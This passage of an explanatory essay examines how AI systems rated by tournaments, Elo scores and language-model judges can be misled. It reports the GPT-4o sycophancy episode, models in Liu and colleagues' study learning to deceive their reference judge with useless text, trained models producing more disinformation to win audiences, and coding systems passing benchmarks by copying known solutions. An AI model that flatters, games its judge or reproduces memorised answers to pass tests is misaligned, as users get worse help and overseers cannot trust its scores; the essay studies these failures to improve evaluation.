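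OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The GPT-4o update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

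Before the launch, a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which measures thumbs-up ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and the results were positive. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

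A thumbs-up isn't a match, and OpenAI didn't calculate an Elo rating here. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how much the approval signal contributed. The case matters because users supplied both the training signal and the test. If people like flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will also do well when they compare it with its predecessor. The experts could notice the problem because they asked a different question, whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

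### When quality starts to fall

In the table at the start of this section, choosing by rating still improves quality, but the GPT-4o update left users with a worse model than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by John Schulman, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, measured how this happens. A large reward model stood in for human judgment and labelled the data used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised answers against the small models and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

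They described the optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised system and the original. When they generated n answers and kept the best, the large model's score changed by approximately

d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the small model's errors take over. With invented values of 40 for α and 10 for β, quality is 40 points higher at d = 2, back where it started at d = 4, and 50 points lower at d = 5.

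Picking the best of 27 answers gives a d of only about 1.5, where quality in this example is still near its peak. Reaching a d of 4 would require picking the best of 24 million. Selecting among a few candidates therefore applies only mild pressure. Reinforcement learning, for which the researchers fitted a similar curve, can take a model much further from its starting point.

### Training against a language-model judge

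Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with current language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its judgements, using about 164,000 examples it had labelled. They then used these smaller judges to train three language models, and the reference judge scored those models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

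In the main experiments, the judges gave each answer a score from 0 to 9. Training against the judges that gave this score directly reproduced the old curves. Most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while the reference judge rated them lower and lower. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it either.

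Other judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning to reason at length before giving a score. The reference judge gave increasingly high scores to models trained with these judges, with a sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 training steps. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive the reference judge with text that would have been of little use to a user. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn it about the pattern, but it still failed to detect it.

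A smaller version of the experiment used pairwise judges, which is closer to a tournament. The judge compared a model's answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward was its share of wins. A judge that answered directly agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs, and one that reasoned agreed on 94.8%. As before, training against the direct judge led to severe over-optimisation, and training against the reasoning judge produced a model that won by deception.

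That model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and was nearly two years old. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, it scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4% and 86.8%. GPT-4.1 had taken no part in the training, so the deception also worked on an outside judge. In other work, researchers have obtained high win rates on automatic benchmarks by giving the same answer to every question.

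A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict any of this. In the scoring experiments, a large judge that answered directly scored 87.8 for agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect. Written criteria for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7, but training against it still led to a visible decline. The models that the reference judge rated highly were trained against a small reasoning judge, whose agreement was only 85.9. Training moves a model towards unusual answers, and a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers reveals little about how well it scores unusual ones.

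The study used another language model as its reference judge of quality, and that model was fooled. This is a weakness of the study but also its most useful result, because the researchers would have reported a success if they had stopped at the judge's scores.

### A tournament with independent measures

Researchers at Google DeepMind avoided this weakness by testing their model on questions that need no judge. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, wanted to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and asked Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue each one from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism. Training repeated the following steps:

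1. The model writes eight arguments about the same dilemma.
2. The same model compares all 28 pairs in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the match is a draw.
3. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for draws turns the results into a strength for each argument.
4. The reward is this strength minus a penalty for arguments that are longer than the other seven.
5. Training makes arguments with high rewards more likely.

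The judge seemed sound. On arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters in 78.5% of the pairs where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the arguments. After training, it left more pairs undecided, but it was no less accurate on the pairs it could decide both before and after.

The trained model became more decisive. When the researchers reversed the options in ambiguous moral questions, it changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. It also wrote "must" and "should" more often, two of the words its judge rewarded most.

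The model's judgment did not improve. It picked the correct moral of a fable from five options 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. In 44.0% of everyday conflicts, it sided with the narrator whichever side told the story, little changed from 45.3%. Two variants of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, had the same overall result.

A fall of three points is small, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. No human rated the new arguments, so they may really have been better. In that case the judge rated them correctly, and the mistake was to expect that a model that argues better will also judge better. Either way, the rating would mislead a designer who relied on it, because it rose while the ability the designer wanted did not improve.

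### Correcting the judge by hand

Several recent methods turn judged matches into a training reward in similar ways. In support of this approach, *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) points out that raw scores from a language model are unstable and argues that comparing two answers is a more natural and reliable task than grading one. Comparison may well reduce the noise, but the judge's preferences still affect the reward, and designers have started to correct for them.

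*SERL* (2025) rewards each answer for its share of wins against the model's other answers. It counts only matches between answers of similar length, and gives more credit to a winner that is shorter than the loser. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) judges each pair in both orders and gives the largest reward to the shortest winner. These measures are sensible responses to errors the designers noticed in their judges, but they are also parts of a reward function, which a tournament was supposed to save the designers from writing.

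Such corrections can fail even for the feature they address. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues added a length penalty that cancelled the judge's preference for longer arguments, but the average argument still grew from 780 to 1,078 words. The penalty depended on how much longer an argument was than the others about the same dilemma, so if all eight grow by 300 words, none is penalised more. SERL's correction depends on the ratio of two lengths, which also stays the same if every answer doubles in length.

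### Does a better opponent help?

In a game, an opponent that keeps improving exploits bad habits, as the adversaries that captured KataGo's rings of stones did. One might hope that competition also corrects systems rated by judges, since a rival should be able to find the weakness in a chatbot that wins by flattery and beat it.

A rival can exploit a competitor's flattery only if the judge treats flattery as a weakness. In the Bradley-Terry model with a biased judge, a competitor's strength is its quality plus the bonus it gets from the judge's bias, whoever the opponent is. A stronger opponent lowers its win rate, but its best plan is still to make that sum as large as possible. In Go, the best plan depends on the opponent, so a stronger opponent forces a player to learn something new.

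For example, suppose two companies with equally rated chatbots each have ten days to improve them. A day spent on accuracy adds 5 points to a chatbot's rating. A day spent on tone adds 8 points but doesn't make the chatbot any better. If both companies work on tone, each gains 80 points, so the ratings stay equal and neither chatbot improves. If one switches to accuracy, it gains only 50 points, falls 30 behind and wins 46% of its matches. Both would build better chatbots if they agreed to ignore tone, but neither gains by switching first.

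The race to flatter can end if further work on tone adds fewer points than work on accuracy. Suppose the first four days on tone add 8 points each and later days add only 3. Both companies will then spend the other six days on accuracy. Competition helps in this case, but only after both have spent four days on flattery, which remains in the product.

The DeepMind tournament tests this, because its eight competitors were the same model and improved at the same rate. Competing against each other did not stop their arguments from growing longer or their accuracy on fables from falling. Ratings within the group couldn't show either change, just as Elo ratings don't change when every player in a pool improves equally.

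El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience. Two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. Each model then trained on the winning messages.

After Qwen was trained with the method that also used the audience's comments, its posts won 57.5% of matches against the untrained model's posts, and the share that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. If El and Zou checked one post for each of the 1,024 news stories in their test set, that is a rise from about 17 posts to 49, which is too large to be luck. Their other results are less certain. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches had a relative rise of 14%, but only from about 23 pitches to 27. Disinformation in Llama's social media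 posts fell, even though these posts also won more often.

El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in persuasion was therefore not specific to GPT-4o-mini. But the people were also acting as judges, choosing the pitch that would make them more likely to buy.

Each model went through only one round of training, so the experiment doesn't show what a long contest between rivals would lead to. It does show why an honest rival may not help much. The simulated audience saw the two messages but not the product description or news story behind them, so it couldn't tell which message was accurate or reward a writer for sticking to the facts.

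## Can a different judging procedure or rating rule remove the dependence on the judge?

Neither a different judging procedure nor a different rating rule removes the dependence on the judge, because the match results still come from a judge. A better procedure can reduce the judge's errors, sometimes by a lot, and a better rating rule can remove an error that comes from Elo itself.

### Panels of judges

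Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller language models from different families. Across six data sets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards any one model family, and cost less than a seventh as much.

How much a panel helps depends on how often its members get the same matches wrong. Suppose three judges each pick the better answer in 80% of matches, and the majority decides. The table shows how often the majority is right for different patterns of error. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same matches.

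| Pattern of errors | Correlation between two judges' errors | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never two judges on the same match | −0.25 | 100% |
| Independent | 0 | 89.6% |
| All three on a tenth of matches, otherwise independent | 0.44 | 86.9% |
| Always exactly two judges at once | 0.38 | 70% |
| Always all three at once | 1 | 80% |

The second row shows the usual argument for panels. The chance that at least two of three independent judges are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and the chance that a majority is right approaches 100% as the panel grows. In the third row, adding more judges with the same blind spot could not raise the panel's accuracy above 90%. In the fourth, two mistaken judges outvote the correct one in 30% of matches, so the panel does worse than any of its members.

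Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

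Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that n judges are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a ρ of 0.391, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Ambiguous items don't explain this, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

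On one data set, Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a designer needs an answer key to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first data set, so the panel was a better choice there than a judge picked at random.

More capable judges don't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of answer pairs. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right only 93.3% of the time, because their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety data set, their majority vote was right in 68% of cases, below their average accuracy of 71%. The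 fourth row of the table shows how this can happen.

Extra votes can also make a rating look more certain than it is. For a panel of ten judges with an error correlation of 0.21, Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as independent understated the variance by a factor of 2.85, so the true margin of error was about 1.7 times as wide as the calculated one. In up to 28% of their comparisons, this mistake made an inconclusive difference between two systems appear statistically significant.

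Choosing panel members for their differences helps a little. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth about two votes by a measure like Kohli's. They then took small panels of the most accurate models and replaced at most two members with weaker but less similar ones. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but they needed human labels to choose the replacements.

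In the earlier model of judge bias, a panel's preference for a feature is roughly the average of its members' preferences. Some judges favour longer answers and others slightly favour shorter ones, so a mixed panel could cancel much of the length bias. A preference that all the members share stays in the rating. One such preference may be for answers from models like themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of other models' answers, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

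*JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's members are likely to miss the same factual error. It sends risky approvals to a check against evidence, so the correction in those cases comes from outside the panel.

### Debate before the verdict

A debate can give the judge facts or objections that it would otherwise have missed. In Nair and colleagues' prompt tournament, accuracy was almost ten points higher with a debate than with a single-pass judge. Whether debate helps in other settings depends on who is judging.

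*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, one true and one false. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one claim, accuracy did not improve. This is good evidence that hearing both sides corrects some mistaken beliefs, but the judges still chose the false claim in more than 40% of cases.

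Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. No way of combining several language-model judges significantly improved a group's accuracy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why results like these are mixed. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. The critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique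 provided most of the benefit.

In Nair and colleagues' tournament, the same language model debates and judges, so the critic has no such advantage. This is another reason to suspect that their debates helped partly by providing material for new prompts.

Other forms of discussion also have uneven effects. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two sides work through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but made the two stronger judges slightly worse. When the judges themselves debated, in *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), their biases grew in the first round and showed little sign of shrinking later. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar language models, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. In diverse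 panels, the opposite was true.

Debate is most useful for catching errors of fact or reasoning, which a critic can point out and the judge can check. If two letters of condolence differ in warmth and restraint, a debater can point out both qualities, but the judge still decides how much each matters.

### Written criteria

A rubric, or set of written criteria, can stop the judge from inventing its own standard for each match, and it lets other people see and dispute the standard. It doesn't ensure that the judge applies the criteria correctly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models and found that the two made correlated errors. A vendor had warned that its decision model might read negation and the scope of a criterion too literally. Language models explicitly told to attend to both still repeated nearly all of that model's confident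 errors. The data could not show whether the cause was literal reading, unstated conventions, shared training or disagreement among the human raters.

A designer also has to choose how to combine the criteria. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had judges score answers from 1 to 10 on instruction-following, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency, and averaged the scores. Under this rule, an answer that is two points better on both clarity and fluency beats one that is three points better on factuality, if they tie on the rest. A designer who thinks this is wrong can give factuality more weight, but is then writing part of a reward function by hand.

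### Uncertain verdicts and conformal Elo

Kargi and Salinas studied how far ratings from such judges differ from ratings based on Chatbot Arena's human votes. They first gave the higher-scoring answer a full win, as most tournaments do, and found an average difference of 45.9 Elo points across eight judges. The judges ranked the models well but exaggerated the gaps between them, because a narrow preference counted as much as a decisive one.

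Their first correction turns the judge's lead s, the difference between the two answers' average scores, into a fraction of a win:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

They chose β to fit these fractions as closely as possible to human votes on matches between other models. For the judge Qwen3.5-27B, β was 0.60, so a one-point lead counted as 0.65 of a win and a three-point lead as 0.86. With this change, the average difference across the eight judges fell to 17.9 points, and the order of the models barely changed.

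The second correction puts a margin around each rating that includes the judge's disagreement with people. An ordinary margin covers only luck in the sample of matches, and can be much too narrow. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, for example, changing the judge moved Gemini-2.5's win rate from 79.0% to 49.1%, although the published margins were only 2 and 2.5 percentage points. Kargi and Salinas used a statistical method called conformal prediction:

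1. Take models that already have both a human-vote rating and a judge-based one, and measure the gap between the two.
2. Divide each gap by the standard error of the judge-based rating, which comes from resampling its matches.
3. Find a multiplier q large enough to cover the desired share of these scaled gaps. For 90% coverage with 27 models, q is the 26th smallest value.
4. Give a new model's rating a margin of q standard errors on each side.

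If a new model's rating has a standard error of 10 points and q is 4, its 90% interval is 80 points wide. An interval that accounted only for sampling luck would be about 33 points wide. With full wins, the typical interval was 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. The fractional verdicts narrowed it by 39–70%, and 92–96% of the intervals contained the human-vote rating.

This is an improvement for a developer who wants to predict a model's place on a human leaderboard, because it replaces a falsely precise number with a range that has a tested success rate. But the range describes where voters would put the model, so it reflects their liking for length and flattery. The guarantee also requires new models to resemble the ones used for calibration. A model trained to please this judge could have a much larger gap between its judge-based and human ratings than any of those models,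 so the method is least reliable when someone is optimising the rating.

### When no single rating fits

The remedies so far change the verdicts, but Elo can also go wrong with verdicts that nobody disputes, because it places all competitors on one scale. Suppose three judges rank three letters of condolence. The first judge's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each match goes to a judge chosen at random, the chances of winning are as follows.

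| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 67% | 33% |
| B | 33% | – | 67% |
| C | 67% | 33% | – |

A win rate of 67% corresponds to a lead of 120 Elo points. A would have to be 120 points above B, B 120 above C, and C 120 above A, which is impossible. The best-fitting ratings are equal, so they wrongly predict 50% for all three pairings. More matches wouldn't help. A panel wouldn't either, because deciding each match by majority would turn every 67% in the table into 100%.

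Matches decided by rules can also produce cycles. KataGo beat amateurs, amateurs beat its adversary, and the adversary beat KataGo. A rating rule that allows for cycles therefore addresses a different problem from the judge's errors.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed two such rules in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Their multidimensional Elo gives each competitor a rating r and, in its simplest form, two extra numbers, u and v. The predicted log-odds that A beats B are

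(r_A − r_B) + (u_A v_B − v_A u_B)

The first part is ordinary Elo, apart from the units, and the second can represent a cycle. In the example, suppose all three ratings are 0 and (u, v) is (0.894, 0) for A, (−0.447, 0.775) for B and (−0.447, −0.775) for C. For A against B, the second part is 0.894 × 0.775 = 0.693, which gives A a 67% chance of winning. B has the same chance against C, and C has the same chance against A. Larger pools may need more pairs of numbers.

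The second rule, Nash averaging, deals with a distortion caused by cycles. Adding an exact copy of letter C to the tournament gives B another opponent it usually beats and A another it usually loses to. When everyone plays everyone equally often, B's average win rate rises to 56% and A's falls to 44%, so Elo now ranks B first although none of the letters has changed. Nash averaging instead scores each competitor against a weighted mixture of the competitors, chosen so that none of them beats it on average. Here the mixture gives a third of the weight to A, a third to B, and a sixth to each copy of C. All four letters score the same against it, as the three originals did before.

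These rules represent the results more faithfully, but they give a designer less help in choosing a winner. Competitors rated with three numbers each have no obvious order, and if A, B and C tie, the designer still doesn't know which letter to send. It is also unclear how often the extra numbers matter. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena votes, a system with several numbers per competitor predicted no better than Elo. That suggests cycles between whole chatbots are weak, though cycles between individual answers could be stronger.

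### Training a policy that no rival beats

Cycles are a problem for training too. A reward model that fits the table gives A, B and C equal rewards, so a language model that always produces A scores the same as one that varies its answers. Yet a model that always produces C would beat the one that always produces A 67% of the time.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops the reward for single answers. It uses a preference function P(y beats y' | x), the chance that answer y wins against answer y' to prompt x. A policy, written π, is a language model's set of probabilities for its possible answers. The method looks for

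π* = argmax over π of min over π' of E[P(y beats y' | x)]

where E is the average over prompts, with y drawn from π and y' from a rival policy π'. In words, it chooses the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival. Because each side could copy the other and win half the time, the best achievable value is 0.5, so no rival beats π* more than half the time. In the example, π* produces each letter a third of the time. In practice, the method also penalises both policies for moving too far from a reference model.

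Self-play preference optimisation, which Yue Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, approaches this goal by repeated updates. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(η P(y beats π | x))

where P(y beats π | x) is the answer's average chance of winning against the current policy, and η is a step size. Suppose the policy produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C beats this mixture 54% of the time, A 50% and B 46%. With η set to 1, C's probability rises from 25% to 26.1%, B's falls to 24.0%, and A's stays almost the same. C gains because it beats the answer that the policy produces too often. Over many suitable steps, the average of the policies approaches one that no rival beats.

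The strongest argument for these methods is that they don't assume each answer has a fixed value, an assumption that can be false. When people weigh warmth, honesty and brevity differently, their combined choices may not fit on one scale, and a reward model or an Elo table will then misrepresent some of them. A preference function can store each pair's win rate separately. Its objective also has a clear meaning, and a developer can pursue it, even if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

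But the objective still needs a source for P. Munos and colleagues train a preference model on recorded comparisons, and it can get the judge's preferences wrong, as a reward model can. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, an existing 0.4-billion-parameter network trained on preference data to compare two answers. The objective would need no judge if it compared two ways of playing Go, because the rules of the game could determine P, but when it compares two letters, P is the judge's preference.

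Suppose someone adds a flattering fourth letter, D, which the judge prefers to each of the others 60% of the time. Always sending D is then the policy that no rival beats, whether or not D is the best letter. The method also doesn't protect minorities when there is no cycle. In the college-admissions example, it would never offer the Pell Grant information, because 80% of users prefer the other content.

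Optimising win rates directly doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. Liu and colleagues' pairwise experiment in effect used an estimate of P(y beats π | x) as the reward, and the model learned to win by deception.

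## Which matches outside board games have a result that no judge has to give?

Matches between proofs, programs or forecasts don't need a judge, because a computer can check a proof or test a program, and later events settle a forecast. But someone still has to state the theorem, write the tests or word the forecasting question, so whether a result is settled without anyone's opinion is a separate question from whether it is the result the designer wants. For someone who wants to win at chess, the answer to both questions is yes, but for most other tasks only one answer is a clear yes.

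The table orders the cases roughly by how much of the result is settled without opinion.

| Match | What settles the result | What someone has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Language game | The rules | The skill that the game is supposed to teach |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | The statement to prove |
| Computer program | Automated tests | The tests and the task description |
| Timed task | An automatic scorer | What counts as cheating |
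| Forecast | A later event | The wording of the question |
| Match between judges | An answer key | The key |

### Games played to teach something else

Kuhn poker is a version of poker with three cards and two players. Language models can play it in text, and the rules determine who wins the chips. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by having it play this game against itself. They report that its scores rose by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning.

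The gains therefore carried over to tasks that the model had not practised. They were smaller for a model already trained in reasoning, which improved by 2.0% on average after similar self-play. Part of what the first model learned may have been to work through problems in steps, which the second model could already do.

The rules decided every poker match, but the model's poker rating couldn't show whether its skill had transferred to mathematics. The researchers needed tests with known answers to measure that.

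### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test AI systems on 68 unsolved problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system succeeds if it proves a conjecture or its negation. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other systems solved none.

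The checking procedure assumes that a system may try to cheat. It compiles the submitted proof in an isolated environment and accepts it only if it meets three conditions:

1. The theorem, and every definition it depends on, is identical to the trusted version. This stops a system from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true.
2. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it can't simply assume the result.
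3. The kernel accepts the whole proof when it checks it again from scratch.

Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, the program that runs these checks, and the isolated environment, but all three are the same for every problem. Benchmarks that ask for a number or an example instead of a proof often need a separate checking program for each problem. One such benchmark dropped two problems in July 2026 because their checkers could not reliably recognise correct solutions. Another, HorizonMath, compares formulas with a precise numerical value and then uses a language-model judge to reject answers that merely copy the number.

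People make judgements before the match begins. Bloom chose the problems from 652 open ones and calls his selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". For 17 of the problems, an automated system wrote the formal statement, and Bloom checked that it matched the original problem's meaning. The kernel can't check this because it has only the formal version. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a proof assistant can accept a proof even if the formal statement misinterprets the original problem.

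Such mistakes are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, whose contributors have corrected 291 that did not match the intended problem. In at least 83% of these cases, the original problem was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translation into Lean. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, and when they inspect the proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. A system rewarded for each accepted proof would therefore earn some of its reward by proving faulty statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found similar errors in an older benchmark, where some formal versions left out part of the problem or added an assumption that made the problem easier.

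The original question can also be wrong. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem 124. In Nguyễn's (2025) Lean forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but the proof didn't use it. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, then pointed out that Erdős had left out a key condition when he stated the problem, and that without it the result follows from a known theorem. Aristotle had correctly solved an easier problem than the one Erdős probably had in mind.

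Problem 728 was too vague to have a single correct formal version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says that the first AI proof settled one reading of it. Participants on a mathematics forum then agreed on what Erdős had most likely meant, and a second proof settled that version. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom has also had to interpret many of the entries on his website of Erdős problems.

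*LeanMarathon* (2026) supports its case for formal proof with a Google DeepMind figure. Of 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems that graders marked as correct or incorrect, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". The paper argues that requiring a complete Lean proof prevents these failures. That does rule out invalid reasoning, but a valid proof of a misread problem would still pass.

Even so, a proof checker greatly reduces what people have to judge. The proofs in *LeanMarathon* run from about 4,000 to 14,600 lines, while the statement of a conjecture may take only a few. Mathematicians can also check a statement before anyone has a proof, so nobody can adjust it to fit the solution. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, its Lean proof used a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical changes.

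### Program tests

Software tests are less strict than a proof checker because they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI system receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

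- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded particular details of the code and rejected other correct fixes. In one case they required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The audit focused on tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share may be higher because the 362 unaudited tasks may also contain flaws.

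OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, by an independent auditor, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. This estimate may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes.

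The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could do this if the tests were weak or if it knew the original solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

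Suppose two systems compete for an Elo rating, and a system wins a match if its program passes the tests and its opponent's fails. If the tests reject every reasonable fix, both systems fail and draw, which shrinks the gap between their ratings but favours neither. But if only one system remembers the required function name from its training, it wins every such match. This raises its rating in the same way as a judge's preference for long answers would, and more matches can't remove the bonus, even though no judge is involved.

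Code that passes well-designed tests may still not be what a designer wants. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three software projects to review 296 fixes written by AI, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code and some did not solve the problem.

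The maintainers were inconsistent too, accepting only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had adopted. METR adjusted for this and still found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate. The gap may be smaller for newer systems or in ordinary use, because the systems tested dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, without the feedback a human developer would normally get.

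In a small check of fixes that had failed the tests, METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 problems. OpenAI had selected the tasks where faulty tests were most likely, which may explain why its audit seems to conflict with this result. OpenAI's engineers could point to the exact line of a test that was wrong. Anyone can inspect and repair a test, which is an advantage over a judge whose preferences can only be inferred from its verdicts.

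### Timed tasks and cheating

METR also estimates how long a task an AI system can complete. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the system completes half the time. The calculation is close to an Elo rating in which the tasks are the opponents. If t is the time people need for a task and h is the system's time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

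1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

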